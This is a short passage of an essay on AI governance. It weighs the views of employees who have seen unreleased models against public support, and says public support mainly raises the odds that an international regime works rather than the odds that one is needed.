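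Employees who have worked with unreleased models deserve more attention because they have seen things that outsiders haven't. They are better placed to judge how dangerous the models are than whether states would keep a treaty. Public support matters mainly because governments are more likely to join and enforce a regime that voters want. It therefore raises *q* in the arithmetic of waiting (the chance that a regime works) but has little effect on *p* (the chance that one is necessary).
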